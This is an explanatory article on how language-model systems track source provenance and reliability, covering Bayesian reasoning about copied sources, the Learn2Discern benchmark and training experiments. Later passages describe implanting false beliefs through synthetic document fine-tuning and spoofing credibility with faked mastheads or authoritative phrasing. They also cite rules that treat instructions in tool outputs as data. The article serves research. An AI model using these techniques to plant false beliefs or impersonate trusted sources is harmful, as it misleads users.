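# Representing source reliability and provenance inside AI systems built on language models

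## What it means for a system to represent a source and its reliability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers build them from an enormous quantity of writing, including encyclopedia articles, news reports, textbooks, forum arguments, advertising and satire. This material ranges from nearly always right to hardly ever right. A person who hears that a new drug is dangerous usually remembers, at least roughly, whether the claim came from a pharmacologist or a stranger online, and can trust it less if the stranger later turns out to be a crank. A language model normally has no such memory, because the link between a claim and whoever made it is usually missing from what the model absorbed.

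Several lines of research try to build systems that represent their sources, some by changing how developers train the model and others by building software around it. Such a system must hold a source's identity, and some estimate of how often that source is right, as information it can read, keep and act on, rather than only react to a confident tone or a scholarly layout. Computer scientists call information held this way a first-class property.

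### How the origin of a claim gets lost

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple connected units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and training adjusts them when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). To train a model on text, software first splits documents into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Developers call this stage pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model pretrained on a mix of 6 trillion tokens.

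Pretraining rewards a model for tracking who is speaking only when that helps it predict the next word. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) uses *Moby-Dick* as an example. Most pretraining still feeds text in windows of 8,192 tokens, so the novel is split into 35 fragments, and one from the middle may not mention Melville at all. The dataset's compilers may well have labeled the book "literature", but Freeburg points out that such labels are something "the gradient never touches" (the gradient is the calculation that determines which way to move each weight).

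All the training documents adjust the same weights, so information from different sources is merged. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) describe this process as lossy compression. They trained small models on invented biographies, then tested them on wordings the models had never seen used for the person in question. The models still learned to supply the right birthplace or employer, so they had stored the fact independently of any one sentence that stated it. This makes the knowledge useful, but it also makes the source easy to lose. If an encyclopedia and a hoax site give different birthplaces for the same person, both adjust the same weights, and how often each version appeared can matter more than which source checked its facts. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the parameters, or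 weights, "do not link back to the training data by default."

Some information about a text's source may remain in the text itself. Its style can provide clues, and a model processes a web address printed in the text as tokens, like the rest. Experiments are needed to show whether these clues affect what a model treats as true.

Later training does not restore the missing record. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it on smaller, chosen sets of examples. In the experiments in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), each new fact goes "into weights already changed by earlier updates". Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on facts about new people quickly corrupted what the models had stored about the old ones.

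A model can also draw information from its context, the text it receives at the moment of use, such as the user's question, attached documents, and web search results. This text does not change the weights. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the use of both context and weights by asking models for the capital of France. They instructed the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted their own knowledge. The models answered "Tokyo" when given a document that named Tokyo as the capital, and "Paris", from their weights, when given an irrelevant document about the capital of Canada.

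Sources are easier to track for text in a model's context than for text it learned from in training, because the words are still there and the software that fetched them can record their address. Retrieval-augmented generation builds on this. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia so that it could answer using passages fetched for the question. They named provenance as an open problem for the models they were trying to improve. Fetching documents helps with this problem, though a model with a document in its context may still answer from what it learned in training.

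### Provenance, reliability, confidence and authority

People use the word "trust" for at least four different things in this area.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and through whom it passed. Even a complete record doesn't establish that the information is reliable, because the original source may have made it up.

Source reliability is the probability that a source is right when it makes a claim of a given kind. A football club's website, for example, is an excellent source for kick-off times but a poor one on whether the manager's job is safe, so a single score for the whole site would be wrong about both.

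Confidence in a claim should reflect all the evidence for or against it, so we should still believe that Paris is in France when a habitual liar says so. A model can also be confident in a claim without having any source for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper attributes such errors to the scoring of most tests, which gives a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". Stated confidence is called calibrated when it matches how often the statements are right.

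Authority is the right to give instructions, and it is independent of whether a source is correct. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, assigns each instruction an authority level and uses a "chain of command" to reconcile conflicting instructions. A sports page may report last night's score correctly, but it has no authority to tell an assistant to forward the user's mail. A user is entitled to ask for a speech arguing that the moon landings were faked, but this entitlement is not evidence that they were. OpenAI also trains models to rank instructions by "trust level", where "trust" refers to whose instructions to follow. A system could rank its instructions perfectly without knowing which of two newspapers to believe.

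### One claim, two sources

A small calculation shows why reliability and provenance have to travel together. Take a claim that is as likely true as false, and a source that is right 90% of the time: it asserts the claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true, and with probability 0.1 if it is false. The source asserts it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

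0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

The effect of a second source is easier to calculate with odds. The claim started at odds of 1 to 1. The first source's assertion is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it raises the odds to 9 to 1. If a second source of the same quality investigates independently and asserts the same thing, its assertion multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99.

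But suppose the second source copied the first. Its agreement is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 0.90. In a middle case, the second source copies half the time and otherwise checks the claim.

| What the second source did | Odds in favour of the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 81 to 1 | 0.99 |
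| Copied half the time, checked otherwise | about 15.5 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Always copied | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |

Each source has an accurate reliability score of 90% in every row, but the right answers differ, so the scores alone can't distinguish the rows. Only the record of who got the claim from whom can. The error from treating copies as independent sources grows quickly with the number of copies. If ten websites reprint one agency story and a system treats them as independent witnesses, it will calculate odds of about 3.5 billion to 1, when the correct figure is still 9 to 1.

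*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the general rule. For a yes-or-no claim, a source of reliability *r* shifts the logarithm of the odds by log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), and the shifts from independent sources add up. A source perfectly correlated with one already counted adds nothing. When a source can be wrong in many ways, the shift also depends on how likely it was to make this particular mistake. Suppose sources report a person's birthday, all 365 dates are equally likely beforehand, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 364. One 90% reliable source still gives a probability of 0.90 for the date it names. Two such sources that independently name the same date give odds of more than 29,000 to 1, because they would rarely make the same mistake. Agreement on a detail is therefore very strong evidence when the sources are independent, and this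 is also where undetected copying does the most damage.

Current models depart from the rule in several ways, though Kawada and Kellis found that they largely discount a message repeated word for word. Literal repeats are easy to detect by comparing the wording, but a news agency story rewritten for a second website looks like an independent source.

### Five tests

Handling the copied story properly takes several abilities, and a system may well have only some of them. Five tests distinguish them: whether the system records source information, whether clever wording can fake that information, whether it survives processing, whether it changes the system's beliefs, and whether the system can report it.

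A system records the source of a claim it holds if something in the system identifies that source without guesswork. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, distinguishes methods that embed traceable markers during training or data preparation from methods that infer provenance afterwards from a model's outputs or internal activity. Only the embedded markers are records in this sense. Inference is hard, according to *DataDignity* (2026), because the answer may be short, paraphrased, or based on a minor detail in a long document.

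A system's label for the source of a text should not change when only the wording does. If someone rewrites a forum post in the voice of a central bank, the label should still point to the forum. Kawada and Kellis distinguish claimed provenance (what a text asserts about its own origin), role-based provenance (the message's slot in the conversation, such as "user" or "tool") and authenticated provenance, which someone establishes outside the text. They argue that if the same transcript could have come from either of two origins, nothing computed from the transcript alone can tell them apart, so anyone who can write that transcript gets the extra credence given to the more trusted origin. All nine models they tested on arithmetic were more likely to accept a wrong number when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is". To meet the requirement, a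 system needs a label that the writer of the text cannot set, such as a code computed with a secret key.

Survival means that information about a claim's source and reliability is kept when systems summarise documents, translate them, or pass notes from one program to another. A system passes this test if "one witness reports a fire" has not become "there was a fire" three steps later. *LaunderBench* (2026) divides the task into identifying where a claim came from, working out how firmly its source allows anyone to assert it, and keeping to that limit in later steps.

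Testing for belief requires an intervention. If the words stay fixed but a 60% source replaces the 90% one, the probability in the worked example should fall from 0.90 to 0.60. If the system learns that the second source copied the first, the probability should drop from 0.99 back to 0.90. A system can store information about its sources without adjusting its probabilities this way. Kawada and Kellis found that the model Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution to a set of logic problems when asked to check them, but adopted all of them when they were offered as suggested answers.

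Reporting is the ability closest to what users already see, since many chatbots attach citations, and it is the easiest to overrate. Source attribution can mean naming a source that supports an answer or naming the source that caused it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced it. To test for influence, they replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original fact had been relying on its weights. Across six fairly small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims, and the rate depended a good deal on how far they moved the date. The four largest models attached citations to at least 89% of these answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers.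 An automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory.

Asking the model directly is somewhat more promising. Afendulev and colleagues removed or swapped the document after the model had answered, and its account of where the answer came from never changed. When they transplanted the internal state left over from answering, the account changed to match the transplanted state. The account therefore draws on a trace of the earlier computation, at least for simple facts, although that trace may record only that a relevant document was available. A system passes the reporting test if it names the sources that produced its answer and altering those sources changes the answer. When the model's memory and the document agree, as with "Paris", removing one may not change the answer, and an accurate report would name both.

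Source representation matters for oversight because a person who checks a system's claim needs to know what it rests on. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023), who wanted every piece of evidence in a system's reasoning to come with its source, describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for a reference and received a nonexistent article attributed to real authors and a real journal. He discovered the error by looking for the article. A citation that is correct but unfaithful is harder to catch because the page exists and supports the claim. The reader becomes more confident, although the page played no part in producing the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that AI tools encourage "automation bias", trust in a system's output without enough scrutiny. But even a careful reviewer who sees two agreeing citations and cannot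 tell that one copied the other will give the claim a probability of 0.99 when the evidence supports 0.90.

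## How current models weigh sources in the Learn2Discern benchmark

Suppose a chatbot answers that Africa has 50 countries, then finds a web page that gives the number as 53. How far it should move toward 53 depends on who runs the page. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) measured whether models take the source into account in this way. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, keeps the wording of a claim the same and changes only the news outlet it is attributed to, which is the intervention the belief test requires. The models moved their answers almost as far toward claims from unreliable outlets as toward claims from reliable ones. Other experiments from the same year found that models strongly prefer some sources over others, so the low scores on Learn2Discern need an explanation.

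### The procedure

In each trial, the researchers ask the model a question with a numerical answer and record its reply. They then tell the model that a named news outlet gave a particular figure, ask for its answer again, and record the second reply. They produce the figure by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so they know exactly how far the figure is from the true answer.

Some of the 4,248 questions come from existing trivia sets and real web searches. Because models may have memorised well-known test questions, the team also wrote new ones from World Bank statistics and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. These sources contain figures that few models will have memorised, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973.

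The reliability scores for the 132 outlets came from an earlier project that had merged several sets of ratings into one number per website. The researchers chose 22 outlets for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability. Famous outlets in the sample are therefore no more likely to be reliable than obscure ones, so a model can't do well just by favoring famous ones. The researchers sampled from over 2.8 million possible combinations of question, outlet and multiplier, and ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.

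Ashkinaze and colleagues score the replies against three rules, which they call axioms. A model should move further for a more reliable source. It should move further when the claim would bring it closer to the truth. And if its first answer was right, it should keep it. Write P₁ and P₂ for the first and second answers, C for the claimed figure, T for the truth and R for the outlet's reliability score. Then:

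- size of the move: Δ = |P₁ − P₂|
- improvement on offer: I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|
- source discernment = ρ(Δ, R)
- truth discernment = ρ(Δ, I)

ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It equals 1 when the largest moves always go with the highest scores, 0 when the two are unrelated, and −1 when the largest moves always go with the lowest scores. Africa has 54 countries, so for a model that starts at 50, a claim of 53 is an improvement of 4 − 1 = 3. A claim of 27 gives 4 − 27 = −23, so the model should hardly move. The measure for the last axiom is the share of correct first answers that the model keeps after seeing a wrong claim.

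In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, at least 84% agreed with each axiom, and most said they would trust and use a chatbot less if it broke one.

### What the models did

All 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06 on source discernment. A second measure compares pairs of trials that share a question and a multiplier but name different outlets. The more reliable outlet produced the larger move in 51% or 52% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Six of the models show the pattern:

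| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |

Newer models did better on truth discernment and held on to more of their correct answers. Source discernment went nowhere: GPT-4o scored about twice as high as GPT-3.5-Turbo, then GPT-5 fell back to roughly the older model's level. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest a reason. A model that reasons better can more easily tell that a figure is implausible, but to judge an outlet it needs specific knowledge of that outlet, which training may not have supplied. (Other experiments test whether models can learn reliability from patterns in their training data.)

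The models responded little to sources, and the size of their response correlated about twice as strongly with an outlet's popularity (0.07) as with its reliability (0.03). The researchers suspect that models learn popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness, which is plausible, but both correlations are close to zero.

Models with a wrong first answer moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of all trials) than toward it (21.3%), partly because four of the five multipliers produce false claims. In another 8.2% of trials, the model dropped a correct answer. Models made the best use of outside figures on the question sets they already answered well. This is a concern for retrieval-augmented generation, which developers add to fill gaps in what a model knows.

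### Misjudging an outlet and ignoring one's own judgment

A model could score near zero because its estimate of an outlet's reliability is wrong, or because the estimate is right but the model doesn't use it. To tell these apart, Ashkinaze and colleagues tried a prompt that made the model rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. The prompt also told it to change its answer a lot for highly reliable sources and very little for unreliable ones.

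The models' ratings correlated 0.41 with the expert scores, so they gave a rough indication of which outlets were reliable. The models' moves correlated 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the expert scores. This weak match with the expert scores arose partly because the ratings were often wrong, and partly because the models followed them only loosely, even with explicit instructions.

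The 0.46 correlation between the models' ratings and their moves may overstate how much a model's view of the outlet affects its move. In this prompt the model reads the claimed figure before it rates the outlet, so an absurd figure could lower both the rating and the move, and the two would correlate even if the model had no settled view of the outlet. As a rough check, if reliability affected the moves only through the models' ratings, the moves would correlate with the expert scores at about 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The observed correlation is half that. Ratings that shift with the claim would produce such a shortfall, and asking for the rating before showing the claim would test this explanation.

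Other prompts had mixed effects. When the researchers told models to treat the task as a Bayesian calculation, source discernment rose, but the models also updated too much overall and gave up more correct answers. Asking a model to check whether its first answer was right helped it keep correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of how well models responded to the truth of a claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend such instructions as a low-effort measure for deployed systems, but a source discernment of 0.089 is still close to chance. Some retrieval systems instead estimate reliability outside the model and weight documents by it.

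### Experiments that find strong preferences

For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets. The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that puts articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. When they swapped the outlet names among the articles, many of the models' choices followed the names. Models often chose stories with a right-leaning perspective once those stories carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced the preference, and sometimes strengthened it.

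In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources instead of real outlets. They showed 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. Each table carried the name of a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user. The researchers measured how far these names shifted the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models favored both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

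Repetition reversed the models' preference for government sources. When one social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's table appeared once, all 13 models swung to the repeated version, by 30 percentage points on average. The swing was 34 points when two different users each had a table, but only 6 points when both users were named above a single table, and in that case the models still favored the government. The models therefore gave more weight to an extra copy of the text than to an extra source, when they should do the reverse. This conflicts with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models largely discount word-for-word repeats. The setup may explain the conflict, since Schuster and colleagues used invented facts and read off the probabilities of single-token answers, which left no room for reasoning.

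Training can reduce the repetition effect. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect by 78% when government sources were set against social media, and the model still preferred the government sources.

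Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked for such preferences inside vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changing only the masthead, and asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. In one model, the odds of "Yes" over "No" were more than 500 to 1 with the *New York Times* masthead and about 1 to 100 with the *National Enquirer* masthead. Across eight outlets, the model's ordering correlated 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news publishers. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.00.

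To find where the judgment forms, Liao and Cao copied the model's internal state at a given layer from a run with one masthead into a run with another. Doing this in roughly the first 60% of the 28 layers had almost no effect on the answer. The answer began to shift at layer 19 and had changed sign by layer 21. In a model from a second family, the shift began at about the same relative depth. These models therefore encode something like a reputation for each outlet, and it affects their answers.

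The masthead counted about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's sourcing. Some of that weight is reasonable, because the question was about the source. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the masthead's effect by 89%. But the models credit an article with the reputation of whichever outlet is named on the page, and anyone can put the *New York Times* masthead on a screenshot.

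### Why a strong preference can come with a low score

A strong preference can have little to do with reliability. A model that always chose the more famous outlet would have a source discernment close to zero in a sample like Learn2Discern's, where fame and reliability are unrelated. Khan and colleagues found several preferences that reliability can't explain. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its own name but only 53% of the time under its handle on the social network X. Some models favoured accounts with fewer followers, and others favoured accounts with more.

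Fame can't be the whole explanation, because it had little effect in Learn2Discern either. The tasks also differ. Khan and Schuster and their colleagues made models choose between sources, with little or nothing else to separate the options, and a choice exaggerates small differences. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts at even odds, a source that is right 80% of the time affirms it, and a source that is right 75% of the time denies it. The first source multiplies the odds by 4 and the second divides them by 3, which leaves odds of 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%. A model that always picks the more likely answer will side with the better source every time. If the model sees only one of the sources, the probability that the source is right is 80% or 75%, a difference that would hardly show. Learn2Discern is more like this second case, because the model is shown one outlet at a time and has already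 given its own answer.

The choice of outlets also matters. Liao and Cao used eight well-known outlets, including some with extremely good or bad reputations. A third of Learn2Discern's outlets are in the lowest popularity level, and a model may know nothing about many of them.

Models weigh sources better when given each source's track record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. On new forecasts, all six models gave the better forecaster's word more credence, by 16 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, records of 90% and 50% justify a gap of about 40 points, so the best models came close to the correct gap. In Learn2Discern, the model gets only the source's name and has to supply the track record itself.

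### Limits of the benchmark

Learn2Discern uses numerical questions because its formulas require a distance between answers. Δ is in the units of the question, so a small change to an answer in the thousands outweighs any change to a percentage, and mixing units can hide a modest effect of the source. Comparing paired trials avoids this problem because both trials share a question, but it also showed almost no effect. Ties count as half a win, so this comparison slightly understates the effect. If half the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable outlet won 54% of the rest.

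The axioms are also in tension. A model that has the correct answer should keep it no matter which outlet contradicts it, so the more correct answers a model keeps, the fewer trials can test its source discernment. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers, and on those trials the outlet rightly made no difference.

Giving each outlet one overall score causes a different problem, because the raters were judging news sites, not how well those sites know the teacher-to-pupil ratio in Angola in 1984. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that ratings for each combination of source and claim don't exist at scale. Models do treat the same source differently depending on the subject. In Khan and colleagues' tests, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it appeared with medical papers and 19% of the time when it appeared with computer vision papers. In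 Guan's village, five of the six models gave the better forecaster's record 18 to 30 points of weight on natural explanations of local events, such as a fever that came from goat pens, but at most 6 points on explanations involving spirits. With a single score per outlet, researchers can't tell whether a model is sensibly limiting its trust to certain subjects or is just insensitive to reliability.

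Some of the limits are less sensible. Guan also gave the models meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. The models rated the spiritual leader as more credible in ten of twelve tests, whereas people in an earlier study had favoured the scientist. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, still without meaning, the models favoured the physicist in ten of the twelve.

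In the standard trial, a user reports what an outlet said, and a model may reasonably doubt the report, especially when the figure is absurd. If a stranger says that Reuters puts the number of African countries at 162, Reuters probably never said it. A model that reasons this way would ignore the claim however much it trusts Reuters. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this hearsay explanation by telling two models that they had searched the web and verified the outlet's figure, or by presenting the figure as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, and no value differed significantly from zero. This is decent evidence against the hearsay explanation, but both models were small (GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini), and the "search result" was a single line with no accompanying article.

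Phrasing affects how readily models accept a claim. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented a range of open models with false statements phrased in 19 ways. Appeals to authority, such as "According to the World Factbook", persuaded the models more than average, and reports of what somebody believes persuaded them less. Learn2Discern uses the same phrasing for every outlet within a trial type, so phrasing alone can't favour one outlet over another, though it can reduce how much any outlet sways a model.

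GPT-5 is the newest model with a Learn2Discern score. Guan's study covers GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it uses different tasks, so it isn't enough to determine how later models would score on Learn2Discern.

### What developers ask for

At least one developer, Anthropic, asks its models for something close to source discernment. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should use good judgment about documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The passage does not specify how Claude should recognise an unreliable website or how much less it should believe one. The only Claude model in Learn2Discern, Claude 3.5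 Sonnet, predates the document, so its low score does not show whether the guidance has worked.

Anthropic also wants Claude to treat any instructions inside such material as information, not as commands. OpenAI adopted a similar rule. Under an early version of its Model Spec, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models assume that quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and treat instructions in them as information. Like OpenAI's chain of command, these rules concern who has the authority to instruct a model. They help when a web page gives an assistant orders, but not when it gives a false figure, because "untrusted" covers both a national statistics office's website and a hoax site.

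## Whether models learn from training data which sources to believe

Learn2Discern shows a model the outlet's name and its claim together. But most of what a model knows comes from training, where the evidence about a source is scattered across documents. One document contains a tabloid's claim, and others elsewhere in the training data may or may not support it. A model could in principle learn from such patterns that some sources are more consistent with the rest of its data than others, and then learn more from new documents from those sources.

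In small, artificial experiments, models learn from training data which sources to believe. Yet models also come to believe documents that open with a warning that their contents are false. These findings are hard to reconcile. Both concern what a model internalises, meaning what it treats as true when it answers later questions.

### Two invented news outlets

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" to mean reaching a conclusion through reasoning that appears nowhere in the model's context. In his example, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two facts that it learned separately. Judging a source from training data requires more, because the model has to infer the source's record from many documents.

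In an early test, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, and the share of these that agreed with an outlet set that outlet's reliability. At 75% reliability, for example, three quarters agreed with TechNews and the rest with BusinessNews.

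The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports. It gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews had been 100% reliable, 100% of the time when it had been 90% reliable, and 92% of the time when it had been 75% reliable. When the outlets were equally reliable, it gave TechNews's version 60% of the time. So the model had learned which outlet to follow without any explicit statement of this in the data.

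The test made the model choose between two outlets, which exaggerates small differences in trust, so the 92% is not a degree of belief. The model also only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues got inconclusive results in some early experiments that required it to behave like the chatbot the more reliable outlet had described.

### Tags with a track record

A model can favour one source's answers without learning any differently from that source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) looks for a change in the learning itself. The paper uses "implicit meta-learning" to mean that a model learns how much to learn from a kind of text, although the training wasn't designed to teach it that.

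The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each person on topics such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. In most of the data, a random alias replaced the person's name. Short "definitions" linked aliases to names, and each began with a tag, a random string of six characters, that stood in for a source. Because the tags had no meaning, any difference in how the model treated them had to come from the fine-tuning.

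In one example, the alias *dax* stands for Charles Darwin, and the two tags are *fjorpa* and *zwibbe*. The alias first appears in the second stage.

**Stage one** teaches the model which tag marks reliable definitions, using other people's aliases. Definitions and questions are separate documents. When a *fjorpa* definition links an alias to Cleopatra, the answers to questions about that alias fit her, such as "queen". When a *zwibbe* definition links an alias to Socrates, the answers fit somebody else, such as a person who lived in the UK. Only the *fjorpa* definitions help the model predict the answers.

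Stage two contains new definitions, such as "fjorpa dax Charles Darwin", but no questions. Afterwards, the researchers ask the model what *dax* did for a living. A model that has internalised the definition will answer as if *dax* were Darwin. Other new aliases get definitions that begin with *zwibbe* instead. The test scores answers as if every new definition were correct, so a model that ignored the tags would do equally well on both kinds.

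The model answered questions about aliases better when their definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people into groups. The training error was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce them equally well but made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering questions.

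When a tag matched the answers only half the time, it had no effect on the model. At 95%, the tag began to outweigh the evidence in the question documents. The model internalised a definition more when it had the reliable tag and the documents contradicted it than when it had the unreliable tag and the documents supported it. A model could therefore accept a false claim from a source with a good record despite direct evidence against it.

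The effect became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because the task depends on background knowledge, such as where Socrates lived, that small models may lack. They reproduced the effect in three other language models and an image classifier. They also reproduced it weakly in a small model that they trained from scratch on number puzzles.

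When models were asked directly who an alias stood for, the effect appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

One result fits this account poorly. Some of the new definitions in stage two carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. A reader who had kept track of the sources would trust an unknown one less than one with a perfect record. The researchers could not explain the result, and it reversed when they merged the two stages into one. Stage one may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag. It may also have made both familiar tags less effective for a type of question that did not appear in that stage.

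### Where the effect might come from

The explanation with the most support concerns the gradients that move the weights during training. Write g_d for the gradient of a definition and g_q for the gradient of a question about the same alias. If training takes a small step of size η on the definition, the error on the question changes by roughly

−η (g_d · g_q).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the definition also reduces the error on the question. It has no such effect if the gradients are unrelated. Stage one may have moved the model to a point where the gradients align better for definitions with the reliable tag than for the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients and found this difference, even for definitions that the model had not yet trained on.

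The reason the gradients align is less clear. Training in small batches is known to favour aligned gradients, and the effect weakened as the batches grew and nearly vanished when each step used essentially the whole dataset. But the models also did worse at everything with large batches, so the comparison doesn't establish that small batches explain the alignment.

The model might instead store both kinds of definition and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. If so, some sign of the tag should be present inside the model while it answers. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell which tag an alias's definition had carried. The probe failed with the standard word order. This is some evidence against selective retrieval, at least in its simple form. It also means the model's beliefs depended on the source even though the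 source was not readily recoverable, so the model passes part of the belief test and probably fails the recording test.

When the alias came before the tag, the probe succeeded. A likely reason is that the model then had to predict the tag from the alias, and so had to store a link from one to the other. With the tag in front, training never required that link. Whether a model keeps a readable record of its source may therefore depend on something as minor as where the label sits. (Developers who attach web addresses to pretraining documents usually put them at the front.)

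Krasheninnikov, in a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, argues that learning that one tag means "is" and the other "is not" doesn't explain why the model would change how it updates, since it could use those meanings only when a definition was in its context. The team also tried the words "is" and "is not" as tags, without stage one. The model internalised the "is" statements better on direct questions about names, but not on questions about attributes such as country. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related reading, in which the model infers the source's reliability as a hypothesis that would explain the training data.

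On any of these accounts, training favors sources that help predict other text, and those sources need not be accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could gain credibility this way, because many documents support one another. The ten websites that reprint one agency story have the same effect, since each copy makes the agency look like a better predictor of other documents and the training procedure does not discount copies.

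*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides a small piece of supporting evidence. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on maths problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, then measured how much probability the models gave the correct solution. A model that merely copied the training frequencies would score 50%. The score fell from about 55% to 43% when the errors followed a rule whose cue the models could learn.

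### Documents that announce they are false

A meaningless tag can change what a model learns. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that a sentence stating that a document is false usually doesn't have the much larger effect one might expect.

The researchers were studying synthetic document fine-tuning, which implants a false belief by training a model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages, all written as if the false claim were true. Safety researchers can use the technique, for instance, to see how a model behaves when it believes something untrue about its situation. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible news (Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS) through subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs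 itself by absorbing methane) to what they call egregious falsehoods (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

A model can repeat a claim without believing it in any useful sense, so they measured belief in three ways:

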